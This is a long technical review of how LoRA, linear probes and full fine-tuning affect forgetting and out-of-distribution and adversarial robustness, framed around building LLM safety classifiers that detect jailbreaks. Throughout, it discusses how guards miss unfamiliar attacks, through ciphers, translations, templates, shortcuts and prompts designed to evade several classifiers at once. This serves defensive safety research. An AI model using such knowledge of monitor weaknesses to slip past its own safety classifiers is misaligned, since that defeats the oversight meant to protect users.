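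The contrast between the two methods is weaker in real training. Adam rescales the gradient of each weight, so full fine-tuning can also change the output on an input orthogonal to the training input. For example, u = (1, −2) is orthogonal to the training input x = (2, 1), but an optimizer that uses only the signs of the gradient moves a row of W along (1, 1), which isn't orthogonal to u. In a deep network, training the earlier layers also changes the inputs to later ones, and the layer inputs from two texts are rarely orthogonal. LoRA's random terms may also partly cancel across layers. The derivation shows that LoRA isn't guaranteed to protect unfamiliar inputs, but we can't use it to predict which method will change the outputs on these inputs more in practice.

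### Measured changes in the features

Studies disagree on how much low-rank adaptation changes a model's features. Most measure the change with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how similarly two sets of features arrange the same inputs. A score of 1 means the arrangements are the same up to rotation and scaling.

*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) found a CKA similarity above 0.93 between the original and adapted features of a language model at every layer and rank it reports. But the part LoRA added was very different from the original features in the middle layers, with a CKA of 0.05 to 0.08 at one of them. Overall similarity can therefore be high even when a small change matters to a classifier, because the classifier head's output depends on only one direction in the features.

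In two image studies, full fine-tuning changed the pretrained model's features more than LoRA did. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) found the difference mainly in the deeper layers. In *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP*, Xia (2026) reports that after training on satellite images, average CKA similarity to the pretrained model was 0.82 with LoRA and 0.69 with full fine-tuning.

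*Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) first reached the same conclusion and then reversed it. The first analysis compared models with different ranks and sample sizes. When these were matched, LoRA moved further from the pretrained features than full fine-tuning did in both kinds of medical image, at both ranks and in every block. This is probably because full fine-tuning used lower learning rates in the earlier layers, while LoRA used the same rate in every layer. Which method changes the features more can therefore depend on how each is trained.

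Xia's main experiment also shows how much learning rates matter. After training CLIP on satellite images or pet breeds, Xia tested whether it could still recognise the everyday objects in CIFAR-100 without further training. The original model's accuracy was 60.2 percent. For models trained on pet breeds, average accuracy over the four learning rates used with both methods was 58.0 percent with LoRA and 8.5 percent with full fine-tuning.

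Those averages make LoRA look better than it was, because at the lowest learning rate it had barely learned the new task, reaching 19 percent accuracy on pet breeds. It is fairer to judge LoRA at its best tested rate, where it reached 91.9 percent on pet breeds and kept 51.9 percent on CIFAR-100. Full fine-tuning reached at most 91.2 percent on pet breeds, and its CIFAR-100 accuracy was far lower than LoRA's at every rate tested for both. LoRA's best rate was also the highest tested, so a higher one might have changed the result.

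### Learning less and forgetting less

In "LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less," Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on code or mathematics, using either continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of raw text or instruction training on question-and-answer pairs. To measure forgetting, they averaged accuracy on three tests of commonsense reasoning and school science. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method.

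The scores in the table are percentages. LoRA uses rank 256, except for the general score after training on code instructions, where it uses rank 64. The new-task scores are each method's best, but the general scores often come from different points in training.

| Training | New task, full | New task, LoRA | General tests, full | General tests, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 26.3 | 22.4 | 54.5 | 61.7 |
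| Code, instructions | 49.7 | 49.8 | 41.4 | 50.9 |
| Mathematics, raw text | 29.3 | 20.3 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| Mathematics, instructions | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 56.7 |

LoRA kept 7 to 10 points more general ability than full fine-tuning after training on code, but its advantage was less than a point after training on mathematics. It learned much less than full fine-tuning from raw text, though high-rank LoRA nearly matched full fine-tuning when trained on instructions.

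A model that changes less will forget less, so it is more useful to compare models that have learned the same amount. In code instruction training, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on the programming test and still forgot less. It also forgot less than full fine-tuning with weight decay or dropout, two standard ways of limiting overfitting. In mathematics, full fine-tuning offered the better trade-off between learning and forgetting. Biderman and colleagues concluded that the better method depends on the dataset.

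Although LoRA reduces forgetting, the losses can still be considerable. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that ordinary LoRA training substantially reduced performance on the model's earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to the weights that mattered most for those tasks recovered about four points.

### Intruder dimensions

LoRA and full fine-tuning can reach the same accuracy with very different weights. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the two using the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum

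W = σ₁p₁q₁ᵀ + σ₂p₂q₂ᵀ + …

Each term maps one input direction qᵢ to an output direction pᵢ and scales it by a strength σᵢ. The directions are called singular vectors, and those with the largest σᵢ affect the output most.

An intruder dimension is a singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix that isn't similar to any singular vector of the pretrained one. To count them, Shuttleworth and colleagues:

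1. decompose the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of a matrix;
2. take the ten strongest singular vectors of the fine-tuned version;
3. compute the cosine similarity of each with every pretrained singular vector;
4. count those whose highest similarity is below a chosen threshold.

At common ranks, LoRA added strong new directions, called intruder dimensions, to the models' weight matrices. Full fine-tuning added almost none and mostly made small adjustments to existing directions. These results come from RoBERTa classifiers trained on six tasks and Llama models trained on code, mathematics and chat.

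The RoBERTa models had nearly the same accuracy on their new tasks with LoRA as with full fine-tuning. In the main experiments, the LoRA models forgot less, as measured by their loss on samples of RoBERTa's pretraining text. This extends Biderman and colleagues' result to cases where LoRA models had learned as much as fully fine-tuned ones.

At the highest learning rates, the result reversed and LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained rank-8 LoRA on one of the tasks at several rates. After five epochs, the models had similar test accuracy, but those trained at higher rates had more intruder dimensions and forgot more. The rank correlation between the number of intruder dimensions and forgetting was 0.97, while neither tracked test accuracy.

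There are at least two plausible reasons for this. First, LoRA puts its whole update into a few directions learned from a small dataset, and a large enough update can make one of them stronger than the directions from pretraining. Second, because the update is a product of two trained matrices, it can grow faster than either matrix. In Chen and colleagues' formula for the change in features per step, the second term grows with the square of the learning rate, so doubling the rate can quadruple the change. Under the same assumptions, the change only doubles in full fine-tuning.

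Shuttleworth and colleagues also tested whether the intruder dimensions cause the forgetting. After training, they weakened the top intruder in each matrix without retraining the model. In one RoBERTa model, a 30 percent reduction in the intruders' strength removed a third of the forgetting and left test accuracy unchanged. Weakening pretrained directions of similar strength made forgetting worse. This is good evidence that the intruders interfere with what the model learned in pretraining, although the benefit of weakening them varied. In a Llama model trained on code, the largest reduction removed only 13 percent of the forgetting and lowered accuracy by about 5 percent.

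They found that when the scaling parameter a was fixed at 8 instead of 2r, LoRA models had similar accuracy but forgot more, and even high-rank models had intruder dimensions. A smaller scale s therefore doesn't necessarily reduce forgetting. Biderman and colleagues recommend the highest learning rate that keeps training stable, but their advice is meant for learning the new task. An engineer who also wants to preserve the pretrained features could choose a lower rate from among those with similar validation accuracy.

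Repeated updates may cause more damage. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each LoRA update into the weights before starting the next. They retrained the head before testing each task, so the results mainly measure how useful the features still were. LoRA lost earlier abilities faster than full fine-tuning at every rank, and intruder dimensions accumulated. A company that updates its guard each time a new attack appears could have the same problem if it merges every update. It could instead retrain a single adapter from the original backbone on all the data.

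### Forgetting and missed attacks

Shuttleworth and colleagues describe models that forget less as generalizing better out of distribution. In their tests, this means predicting ordinary pretraining text or answering general questions. A safety classifier has to separate new attacks from harmless text using a classification head trained on other attacks, and none of the forgetting results measure that.

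Forgetting is different from failing to detect attacks. A linear probe forgets nothing because its backbone never changes, yet Wang and colleagues' probes missed more than half of the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench. Conversely, a fine-tuned guard might get worse at school science questions without getting worse at detecting attacks.

LoRA can also do better than full fine-tuning on ordinary text but worse on altered text. In *Look Within or Look Beyond?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained RoBERTa on several language tasks and tested it on AdvGLUE, a set of examples altered to mislead classifiers. With the smaller RoBERTa, LoRA averaged 90.0 percent on the original examples, compared with 88.7 for full fine-tuning. On the altered examples, it averaged 30.9 percent, compared with 36.6. It was slightly ahead on two of the six altered test sets and behind on four. With the larger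 RoBERTa, it trailed by only about 1.5 points on average.

Liu and colleagues also argue mathematically that training fewer weights makes a model more sensitive to such changes. But their bound on how far fine-tuning can move a model's output depends on the size of the update, and training only a few weights can still produce a large update. Their question-answering results are less clear than their AdvGLUE results. Rank-8 LoRA was about two points behind full fine-tuning on altered passages, but it was three points behind on the originals, so its weaker fit could explain the whole gap.

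## What transfer studies in text and images found

Most predictions about how training methods affect the detection of new attacks come from research on other tasks, such as answering questions and recognising objects. In these transfer studies, researchers train models on one dataset and test them on others. In the largest text comparison, LoRA and full fine-tuning were about equally robust. In images, LoRA has often done much better than full fine-tuning, but a fully fine-tuned model can outperform LoRA after a simple adjustment to its weights.

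### Text models with the same familiar accuracy

Models that do better on familiar data usually do better on unfamiliar data too, so a training method can look robust just because it suits the original task. To remove this effect, researchers fit a trend β that predicts a model's accuracy on unfamiliar data from its accuracy on familiar data. They then calculate

effective robustness = accuracy on unfamiliar data − β(accuracy on familiar data).

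In an invented example, fully fine-tuned models that score 90 percent on familiar data typically score 70 percent on unfamiliar data, and those that score 80 percent typically score 58. A LoRA model that scores 80 percent on familiar data and 60 percent on unfamiliar data does worse on unfamiliar data than the best fully fine-tuned models, but its effective robustness is +2 points because it scores 60 rather than the typical 58.

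*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) applied this measure to more than 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion weights. The familiar data was SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. The 15 unfamiliar datasets included questions about news stories, Amazon reviews and medical articles. Among models with the same SQuAD score, those trained with LoRA were about as robust as those that were fully fine-tuned. The same was true of adapters, which are small trainable layers inserted into a frozen network, and of prefix tuning, which trains extra vectors that the network processes along with the text.

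How a model produced its answers mattered more. Fine-tuned models that wrote the answer as text were more robust than those with a new output layer, which fits Raman and colleagues' finding that large, randomly initialized output layers make text classifiers easier to attack. Models prompted with instructions or a few examples, without fine-tuning, were also more robust than fully fine-tuned ones. But higher effective robustness doesn't always mean higher accuracy. The best fully fine-tuned model beat the best prompted model by more than 10 points on SQuAD, and the two scored about the same on the other datasets.

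Toxicity detection is closer to a safety classifier's work than question answering is. *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes it in BOSS, a benchmark of five language tasks. Each task has one training dataset and three test datasets that differ from it. The toxicity models train on public comments from an online platform and are tested on hateful tweets, subtly toxic text that GPT-3 wrote about minority groups, and comments that an automated attack altered to fool a model.

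Yuan and colleagues changed the models' accuracy on familiar data by varying model size, training length, the amount of training data and the number of trained weights. In most of the toxicity tests, performance on unfamiliar data rose linearly with performance on familiar data, but more slowly. The number of trained weights therefore seems to affect performance on unfamiliar data mainly by changing how well the model learns the original task.

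That pattern is little help in choosing a safety classifier. Fomin's probes all ranked familiar prompts almost perfectly, so those scores barely distinguished them, but their results on datasets left out of training varied. The straight-line relationship can also fail when people write test examples to fool a model. On one such BOSS dataset, where models judge how two sentences are related, accuracy first fell as accuracy on familiar data improved, and only later rose.

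BOSS is deliberately harder than a typical change of dataset because it favored test sets on which a fine-tuned model did badly. A sentiment model trained on Amazon reviews scored 92.7 percent on a set of film reviews and 47.4 percent on a set that includes adversarial sentences, so BOSS left out the film reviews and kept the adversarial set. A safety team that chose its test attacks this way could bias its comparison of training methods against the one it used to choose them.

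More recent work hasn't settled how LoRA compares with full fine-tuning on altered text. According to *Small Data, Big Noise* (Cohen, Simai and Shaham, 2026), Liu and colleagues found in 2025 that LoRA did worse on AdvGLUE, while a master's thesis by Ajinkya More from the same year found parameter-efficient methods more robust to noise and attacks.

### A large gap in images

In *Lessons and Insights from a Unifying Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning (PEFT)*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found a much larger difference between methods. They trained CLIP on 100 images from each of 1,000 ImageNet categories, then tested it on a close replica of ImageNet, sketches, artistic renditions and photos that mislead classifiers. The table gives percent accuracy for full fine-tuning and three of the eight parameter-efficient methods in this test.

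| | Familiar images | Average of four unfamiliar sets |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 75.0 | 42.5 |
| Bias terms only | 75.3 | 55.4 |
| Adapters | 75.0 | 56.9 |
| LoRA | 76.6 | 55.9 |

Mai and colleagues found that adapters matched full fine-tuning on familiar images and beat it by 14.4 points on unfamiliar ones, so the adapters' advantage didn't come from learning the original task better. Starting with a random classification head can't explain the gap either, because they built the initial head from CLIP's representations of the category names.

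The learning rate may explain part of the gap. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) found that more aggressive fine-tuning, such as a higher learning rate, could improve accuracy on familiar images while greatly reducing it on unfamiliar ones, and that the most robust settings couldn't be identified from accuracy on familiar images alone. An engineer who chooses settings for full fine-tuning by testing only on familiar data could therefore end up with a model that is less robust than it could have been.

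The contrast with question answering may also reflect what the models could do before fine-tuning. CLIP can already recognise objects in many styles by matching images to captions, and fine-tuning can damage this broad ability, whereas many of the question-answering models had no comparable ability to lose. Safety classifiers built on recent language models may be closer to CLIP, since three of the models that Wang and colleagues tested could identify harmful prompts well when asked directly. If so, the image results are more relevant than they first appear, but none of these studies tests this directly.

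Freezing the backbone doesn't entirely prevent a loss of accuracy on unfamiliar data. Wortsman and colleagues cite results from CLIP's developers, who kept the features fixed and replaced the classifier built from category names with a linear one trained on ImageNet. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.2 to 85.4 percent, but average accuracy on five unfamiliar datasets fell from 73.3 to 71.8 percent.

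### Averaging the old and new weights

Wortsman and colleagues propose a simple way to recover robustness after fine-tuning. If θ₀ stands for all the weights before fine-tuning and θ₁ for the same weights afterwards, the new model uses

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁,

where α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, a weight that moved from 0.40 to 0.60 during fine-tuning goes back to 0.50. The result is still one network, so it takes no more computation to run than the original.

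The recommended value is α = 0.5 when no other information is available. Averaging improved accuracy by 4 to 6 points over earlier methods across the five unfamiliar ImageNet sets, and also improved it on ImageNet itself. On six further tests, including satellite images from other places and times, averaging beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1.7 to 23.2 points and lost at most 0.3 points on familiar images.

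For a matrix with a LoRA update, the average is

(1 − α)W + α(W + sBA) = W + αsBA,

so averaging just shrinks the update. Mai and colleagues applied this to LoRA and corresponding versions to other parameter-efficient methods, averaging the heads as well. Accuracy improved on both familiar and unfamiliar images. But full fine-tuning improved even more, and moved ahead of the parameter-efficient methods on both. The earlier gap was therefore not a fixed cost of training every weight.

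Using this method on a safety classifier requires an original model that can already do the task reasonably well. A decoder that answers "safe" or "unsafe" may qualify, but an encoder with a random new head doesn't, because half of the averaged head would be random. For the encoder, an engineer could first fit a probe, then use the unchanged backbone with the probe's head as θ₀. The engineer would also need to reset the threshold, since averaging changes the scores.

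Averaging two sets of weights can fail when they are too far apart. In *ADAPTERS MIXUP*, Nguyen and Le (2024) trained text classifiers separately on normal text and on text altered by known attacks, then combined the classifiers. The table gives RoBERTa's average accuracy (%) on five language tasks against four attacks that replace words.

| | Normal text | Attacked text |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on normal text | 91.7 | 49.7 |
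| Trained on attacked text | 55.7 | 69.8 |
| Trained on both | 89.8 | 65.6 |
| Average of two whole models | 77.1 | 59.8 |
| Average of two adapters | 90.6 | 66.7 |
| Adapter mix chosen for each input | 91.6 | 71.4 |

Averaging two whole models lowered the score on normal text by almost 15 points compared with training on normal text alone. Averaging adapters lowered it by only about one point, probably because both models shared the same frozen backbone. Wortsman and colleagues instead average a model with its own starting point, so these results don't rule out averaging fully fine-tuned text models. They do suggest that a company with separate guards for different attacks can merge them more easily if they are adapters on one backbone.

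The last method in the table gives more weight to the adapter trained on attacks when the two adapters' uncertainty suggests the input is an attack. This could fail against an attacker who finds inputs the ordinary adapter confidently gets wrong. The results also cover only attacks in the training data.

Later work has extended weight averaging to language models that write answers. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averaged early and late versions of models trained on reasoning problems. The aim was to combine the early version's variety of answers with the later version's accuracy. The result is encouraging for averaging in large language models, but producing varied solutions is very different from detecting a new attack.

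### Adding an adversary

Safety classifiers face an adversary, but no adversary chose the unfamiliar data in the studies of question answering and CLIP. Awadalla and colleagues excluded adversarial changes, and Wortsman and colleagues chose natural changes because they better represent the world "when no active adversary is present".

Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, measured both kinds of robustness as training progressed. They trained 231 image models with seven methods: full fine-tuning, linear probing, LoRA and four other parameter-efficient methods. For five datasets, they used each model's gradients to find changes of at most 1/255 of each pixel's range that would make the model fail.

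On Caltech256, a collection of photos of 256 kinds of object, LoRA, adapters, bias-only training and full fine-tuning all reached about 90 percent accuracy on normal images within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on attacked images peaked near 25 percent at around step 400, then fell to about 10 percent by the end of training. Choosing when to stop training by accuracy on normal images would have missed the most attack-resistant version.

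Accuracy on unfamiliar images, by contrast, rose with ordinary accuracy and then levelled off, declining only slightly later. Li and colleagues measured this by training models on one visual style, such as clip art, and testing them on others, such as photos. A classifier's performance on new datasets may therefore be a poor guide to how well it withstands adaptive attacks.

The ranking of methods also differed from that in earlier image studies. Averaged over the training styles, peak accuracy on new styles ranged from 61 percent for linear probes to 73 percent for full fine-tuning, and the other methods were fairly close to each other. Kumar and colleagues found that probing did better on average, but their largest gaps came from CLIP, while the models in this study used a backbone pretrained on labeled photos. The quality of the frozen features could explain the disagreement.

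Li and colleagues combined accuracy on normal and attacked images into one score, based on the best trade-offs each method reached during training. LoRA scored higher than full fine-tuning on four of the five datasets, and full fine-tuning scored higher than probing, which trains only the head, on all five. Bias-only training scored highest on the two simplest datasets, and a compact adapter scored highest on the other three.

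Ruan, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Robustness of Parameter-Efficient Tuning for Image Classification*, concluded that probes resist attacks better than LoRA, but this depends on whether resistance means losing less accuracy or having higher accuracy under attack. Averaged over three groups of image tasks, a repeated gradient attack cut the probes' accuracy by 33.4 percentage points and LoRA's by 35.2. But LoRA was more accurate than the probes both before the attack (69.0 percent compared with 59.5) and after it (33.8 percent compared with 26.2). On one group of tasks, the probes lost fewer points partly because their accuracy was only 35.9 percent before the attack.

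In their other experiment, they developed attacks against each method and replayed them on the others. Attacks on the probe reduced its accuracy to 23.0 percent but left LoRA at 53.1 percent. Attacks developed against LoRA reduced its accuracy to 32.0 percent. Teams testing safety classifiers therefore need to develop attacks against each one, because replaying a probe's jailbreaks on a LoRA classifier could greatly overestimate LoRA's advantage.

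Two classifiers can also make different mistakes without anyone attacking them. Mai and colleagues found that parameter-efficient methods with similar accuracy often disagreed on about 20 percent of images, and on about 35 percent in one dataset. Majority voting among the methods improved accuracy on most datasets. Running a probe and a LoRA classifier together might catch more attacks than either alone, but combining their flags could increase false positives, and an attacker could design prompts to evade both.

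Pixel attacks are a poor model of jailbreaks. The attacker in these image studies has the model's gradients and makes changes too small to alter what the picture shows. Someone attacking a safety classifier usually has no gradients but can rewrite the whole prompt, translate it or spread it over several messages. A method that protects against tiny pixel changes may not help a classifier recognise a harmful request when it is placed inside a story.

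There is some evidence that robustness to one attack carries over to others. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes OODRobustBench, a benchmark that tests models on new datasets and new types of attack. Robustness fell considerably in these tests, but models that did better against familiar attacks also tended to do better against unfamiliar ones. The same may not hold for prompts that people keep revising.

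### Adversarial training with few examples

A June 2026 study suggests that LoRA could benefit more than full fine-tuning from practice against altered text. Cohen and colleagues use adversarial training, which makes each training example harder before the model learns from it:

1. Convert the words into vectors and calculate the loss.
2. Find how a small change to each vector entry would affect the loss.
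3. Move every entry by a fixed small amount in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Update the trainable weights using the altered vectors.

The test used a small part of Banking77, a collection of customer questions sorted by purpose. The table gives the gain from adversarial training in percentage points. The three kinds of noise replace, delete or swap words.

| | Clean text | Average over clean text and three kinds of noise |
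|---|---|---|
| LoRA | +23.6 | +19.6 |
| Bias terms only | +16.0 | +12.8 |
| Adapters | +13.3 | +9.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | +1.3 | +0.9 |

Cohen and colleagues suggest that training fewer weights focuses the adversarial signal. Another explanation is that ordinary LoRA had learned the task badly. The gain on clean text was larger than the gain under any kind of noise, which would be odd if the method mainly improved robustness. The table also reports gains without final accuracies, so full fine-tuning may have gained little because it already did well.

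Results on another dataset support this explanation. With 1,000 training examples, ordinary LoRA already reached 89.8 percent accuracy on clean text, and the same adversarial training barely changed accuracy on clean text or text with deleted letters. But adding altered spellings to that training raised accuracy on text with deleted letters from 60.7 to 65.1 percent.

Full fine-tuning can also benefit from adversarial training. When Raman and colleagues used a similar one-step method with full fine-tuning, accuracy under a word-replacement attack rose by 10.8 points on yes-or-no questions and 4.8 points on news topics. Those attacks searched for words that would fool the model, while Cohen and colleagues added word noise without searching. The 2026 results are therefore a reason to try adversarial training with LoRA when data is scarce, but not evidence that LoRA withstands jailbreaks better.

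### Unfamiliar attacks and biased training data

Pretraining can help with some failures but not others. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) distinguishes a failure to extrapolate from a bias in the training data. A model trained on daytime photos of cats and dogs may fail to extrapolate to photos taken at night. If most of the cats in the training photos are indoors and most of the dogs are outdoors, the model may learn to recognise the setting instead of the animal. It will then fail on outdoor cats even though it has seen some. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes a similar distinction between diversity shift, where the new data covers regions absent from the training data, and correlation shift, where the relation between a misleading cue and the label changes.

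Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove a simple version for logistic regression. It assumes that the training inputs leave some directions uncovered and that the training loss has a minimum. With a suitable learning rate, gradient descent from starting weights w₀ then ends at

w = w* + w₀⊥.

The training data alone determines w*. The other term, w₀⊥, is the part of the starting weights orthogonal to every training input. Pretraining can change the starting weights, so it can affect the final predictions only for inputs with a component in directions the training data doesn't cover.

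A hypothetical safety classifier illustrates both cases. It has three inputs: whether the prompt contains a plain-text instruction to override the assistant, whether it uses a certain template, and whether it contains an encoded instruction. The first two are +1 for yes, −1 for no and 0 if unclear. The third is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and is 0 in every training prompt. Half the training prompts are attacks. The plain-text input matches the label 90 percent of the time and the template input 95 percent, and their errors are independent.

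Training gives the first two inputs weights of log(0.90/0.10) ≈ 2.20 and log(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94, whatever their starting weights. A harmless prompt in the attack template therefore scores 2.94 − 2.20 = 0.74, or a 68 percent probability of being an attack. The classifier has learned a shortcut from the dataset, and better pretraining doesn't remove it from this classifier.

The third weight never changes during training because its input is always 0. Suppose a new attack contains an encoded instruction and the classifier can't detect the other two cues. If pretraining set the third weight to 1.5, the classifier gives the attack a probability of 82 percent. If the weight started at 0, it gives 50 percent, which is no better than a guess.

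Experiments with image networks produced broadly similar results. Cohen-Wang and colleagues altered ImageNet in four ways and compared fully fine-tuned pretrained models with models trained from scratch. Pretraining added substantial effective robustness when the test images had an unfamiliar tint or were upside down. It added almost none when a tint that had predicted the label in training no longer did, or when only the frequency of each category changed.

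This limits how much the choice between a probe, LoRA and full fine-tuning is likely to help. Preserving pretrained features could help a classifier recognise an unfamiliar attack, but it doesn't stop the classifier from relying on a shortcut that those features already express, as Kale and Vishwanath found with their probes. However, Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that pretrained models may learn more from the few training examples that contradict a misleading cue, which can reduce their reliance on it.

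An engineer can look for both problems in a new test set. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a separate classifier to tell familiar images from new ones, then used its scores to separate new images that could plausibly have come from the training data from those that couldn't. If a safety classifier fails mostly on prompts that resemble its training data, the data probably contains a misleading cue. If it fails mostly on unfamiliar prompts, a better backbone or less feature distortion might help. The split is approximate, since formatting alone can make prompts from a new dataset look unfamiliar.

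Correcting a bias may take only a few dozen examples. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, 24 percent of the women but only 2 percent of the men are blond, so a model can use gender to predict hair colour. Cohen-Wang and colleagues paired photos of women with copies edited to change only the hair colour, for a total of 64 images. A pretrained model fine-tuned on these images was more robust than one fine-tuned on all of CelebA, and it also worked on men, although the 64 images included none.

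For a safety classifier, the equivalent would be pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they contain an attack. Kale and Vishwanath's clean twins are such pairs, but at the default threshold the probe trained with them missed many plain-text attacks in new applications. Hair colour looks much the same on men and women, while attacks in a new application may have less in common with those in the training data.

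## Frozen features against fine-tuned safety classifiers

A separate text classifier, unlike a probe on the deployed model, has to process every prompt itself, so engineers usually build it on a much smaller model. Most comparisons on safety data therefore set a probe on a large backbone against full fine-tuning of a small one. If the probe does well, it could be because its backbone is larger, not because it is frozen. Alderete and colleagues note that published comparisons of guard models change several factors at once. The few studies that train the same backbone in different ways are therefore especially useful.

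### Probes, retrained layers and full fine-tuning on one backbone

Anthropic made the closest comparison of this kind. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, trained classifiers to detect requests for help with biological weapons. Claude 3.5 models wrote about 70,000 training prompts, half harmful and half harmless, from a set of rules about permitted and forbidden content. The researchers then altered the prompts with transformations such as translation, ciphers and jailbreak templates.

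About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts came from a fixed set of dangerous questions, some altered by transformations seen in training and others by transformations held out of it. Another 2,500 were prompts that red-teamers had used to get harmful replies from Claude 3.5 models. The harmless test prompts included OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound harmful, so false-positive rates on this test are higher than they would be on ordinary traffic.

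The researchers trained the largest model of the Claude 3 Sonnet family in three ways. They fitted linear probes to its features, retrained only its last 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers, and trained the whole network. They also fully trained four smaller models from the same family, which need about 25, 9, 2 and 0.6 percent of the largest model's compute.

The company runs a retrained copy of the last layer beside the original, which the chatbot still uses, so retraining doesn't change the deployed model. Both layers use the output of the layers below. The classifier processes the user's prompt followed by a fixed question about whether the text contains harmful biological information, and the retrained layer learns to complete the answer with "harmful" or "not".

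The researchers compared the classifiers by plotting recall against the false-positive rate, on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10 percent, and measuring the area under the curve. False-positive rates from 0.1 to 1 percent matter most in deployment, and the logarithmic scale gives them half of the weight in the score. A linear scale would give them only 9 percent.

The table ranks the classifiers built on the largest model against the smaller ones. The computing figures for the probes and the retrained layer are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the model's design secret.

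| Classifier on the largest model | Added computing (%) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All weights trained | 100 | Best |
| Last layer retrained | 4 | Close to full training, level with the 25% model |
| Probe after the added question | 3 | Between the 2% and 9% models |
| Probe with a moving average over tokens | 0.1 | Between the 2% and 9% models |
| Probe on the average of all tokens | 0.1 | Below the 0.6% model |

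Retraining more layers did not clearly improve scores. The versions with 2 to 16 retrained layers all scored slightly below the fully trained model, and the differences among them were no larger than those between runs that used the same data in a different order.

These results don't fit the simple prediction that frozen features generalize better. On the same backbone, every probe did clearly worse than full fine-tuning, even though many of the test prompts used unfamiliar transformations or came from real attackers. But a classifier that kept everything below the last layer frozen nearly matched one that could change every layer, so the features below the last layer were evidently good enough. The linear probes seem to have missed information in those features. Unlike a linear probe, a full layer can combine information from different tokens and process it nonlinearly.

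The validation losses are harder to explain. Each model trained on each prompt only once, so its loss on the last 100 batches measured how well it handled new prompts from the same source. By this measure, the partly trained models did no better than much smaller, fully trained ones, yet they did far better on the test. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the larger backbone helped them generalize in a way that didn't show up in the validation loss. An engineer choosing by validation loss would have rejected the retrained layer in favor of a worse classifier.

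The pattern partly resembles what Kumar and colleagues found in images, where methods that changed the features less did worse on familiar data but lost less accuracy on unfamiliar data. Here, though, the partly trained models only caught up with full fine-tuning. The shift may have been too mild for feature distortion to matter much, because the training data already contained many languages, ciphers and templates. The study reports only one score for the whole test, so we can't tell whether the ranking differed on the held-out transformations or the red-teamers' prompts.

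The learning rates may have helped the partly trained models a little. The researchers set the rate in inverse proportion to the number of retrained layers because, in early runs on smaller datasets, this rule gave rates close to those with the best test performance.

### The same backbones with different training data

Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, also compared frozen and fine-tuned versions of the same models. They built a classifier called SIREN on each of four Llama and Qwen models and compared it with the released guard that Meta or Alibaba had fine-tuned from that model. SIREN works in three steps:

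1. Fit a linear probe to the averaged features at every layer, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero.
2. Keep the features with the largest weights, and scale each layer's features by how well that layer's probe did on validation data.
3. Join the selected features from all layers and train a small nonlinear network on them.

SIREN trains about 14 million weights on a backbone of 4 billion. Its average F1 score across seven safety datasets was higher than the guard's on every backbone. It led Qwen3Guard-0.6B by 3.9 points, Qwen3Guard-4B by 3.3, the 8-billion-weight Llama Guard 3 by 9.3 and the 1-billion-weight version by 15.

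The comparison gives SIREN an advantage because it was trained on the training portions of those same seven datasets. Datasets define "unsafe" differently, and a classifier that has seen examples from each can learn each one's definition. On the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, more than half of SIREN's total lead came from OpenAI's moderation dataset, where SIREN scored 91.2 and the guard scored 78.3. The guard did better on ToxicChat and on WildGuard's test data.

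Jiao and colleagues also found that the guards' errors varied across datasets. The smaller Qwen guard caught 95 percent of harmful examples in one dataset and 63 percent in another, while SIREN had similar precision and recall throughout. They speculate that pretrained features express general concepts of harm and that safety fine-tuning adds the biases of a particular policy. SIREN's training on all seven datasets could also explain the pattern.

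A dataset absent from SIREN's training gives a fairer test. It contains reasoning that three language models wrote in response to harmful prompts, labeled by human annotators. SIREN again beat the guards, by an average of 11.2 points for the 8-billion-weight models, and the smallest Llama guard did no better than chance. But the two kinds of classifier still learned from different data, so a fully fine-tuned model trained on SIREN's examples might have done just as well.

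### Large frozen backbones against small fine-tuned ones

*Constitutional Classifiers++* made a more controlled comparison on attacks, although the backbones differed. It compared a probe that used features from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 with two fine-tuned classifiers, Claude Haiku 4.5 and an internal model about a third the size of Haiku. All three were trained on data generated in the same way, using rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

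The probe has to score a reply while the model is still writing it, but each training conversation has only one label. A harmful conversation may begin with several harmless paragraphs, and ordinary training would penalize the probe for scoring them as harmless. The researchers dealt with this by averaging the probe's log-odds over the last 16 tokens and weighting the loss at each position t by

w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_j),

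where z_t is the averaged log-odds of harm at that position and the sum covers all positions.

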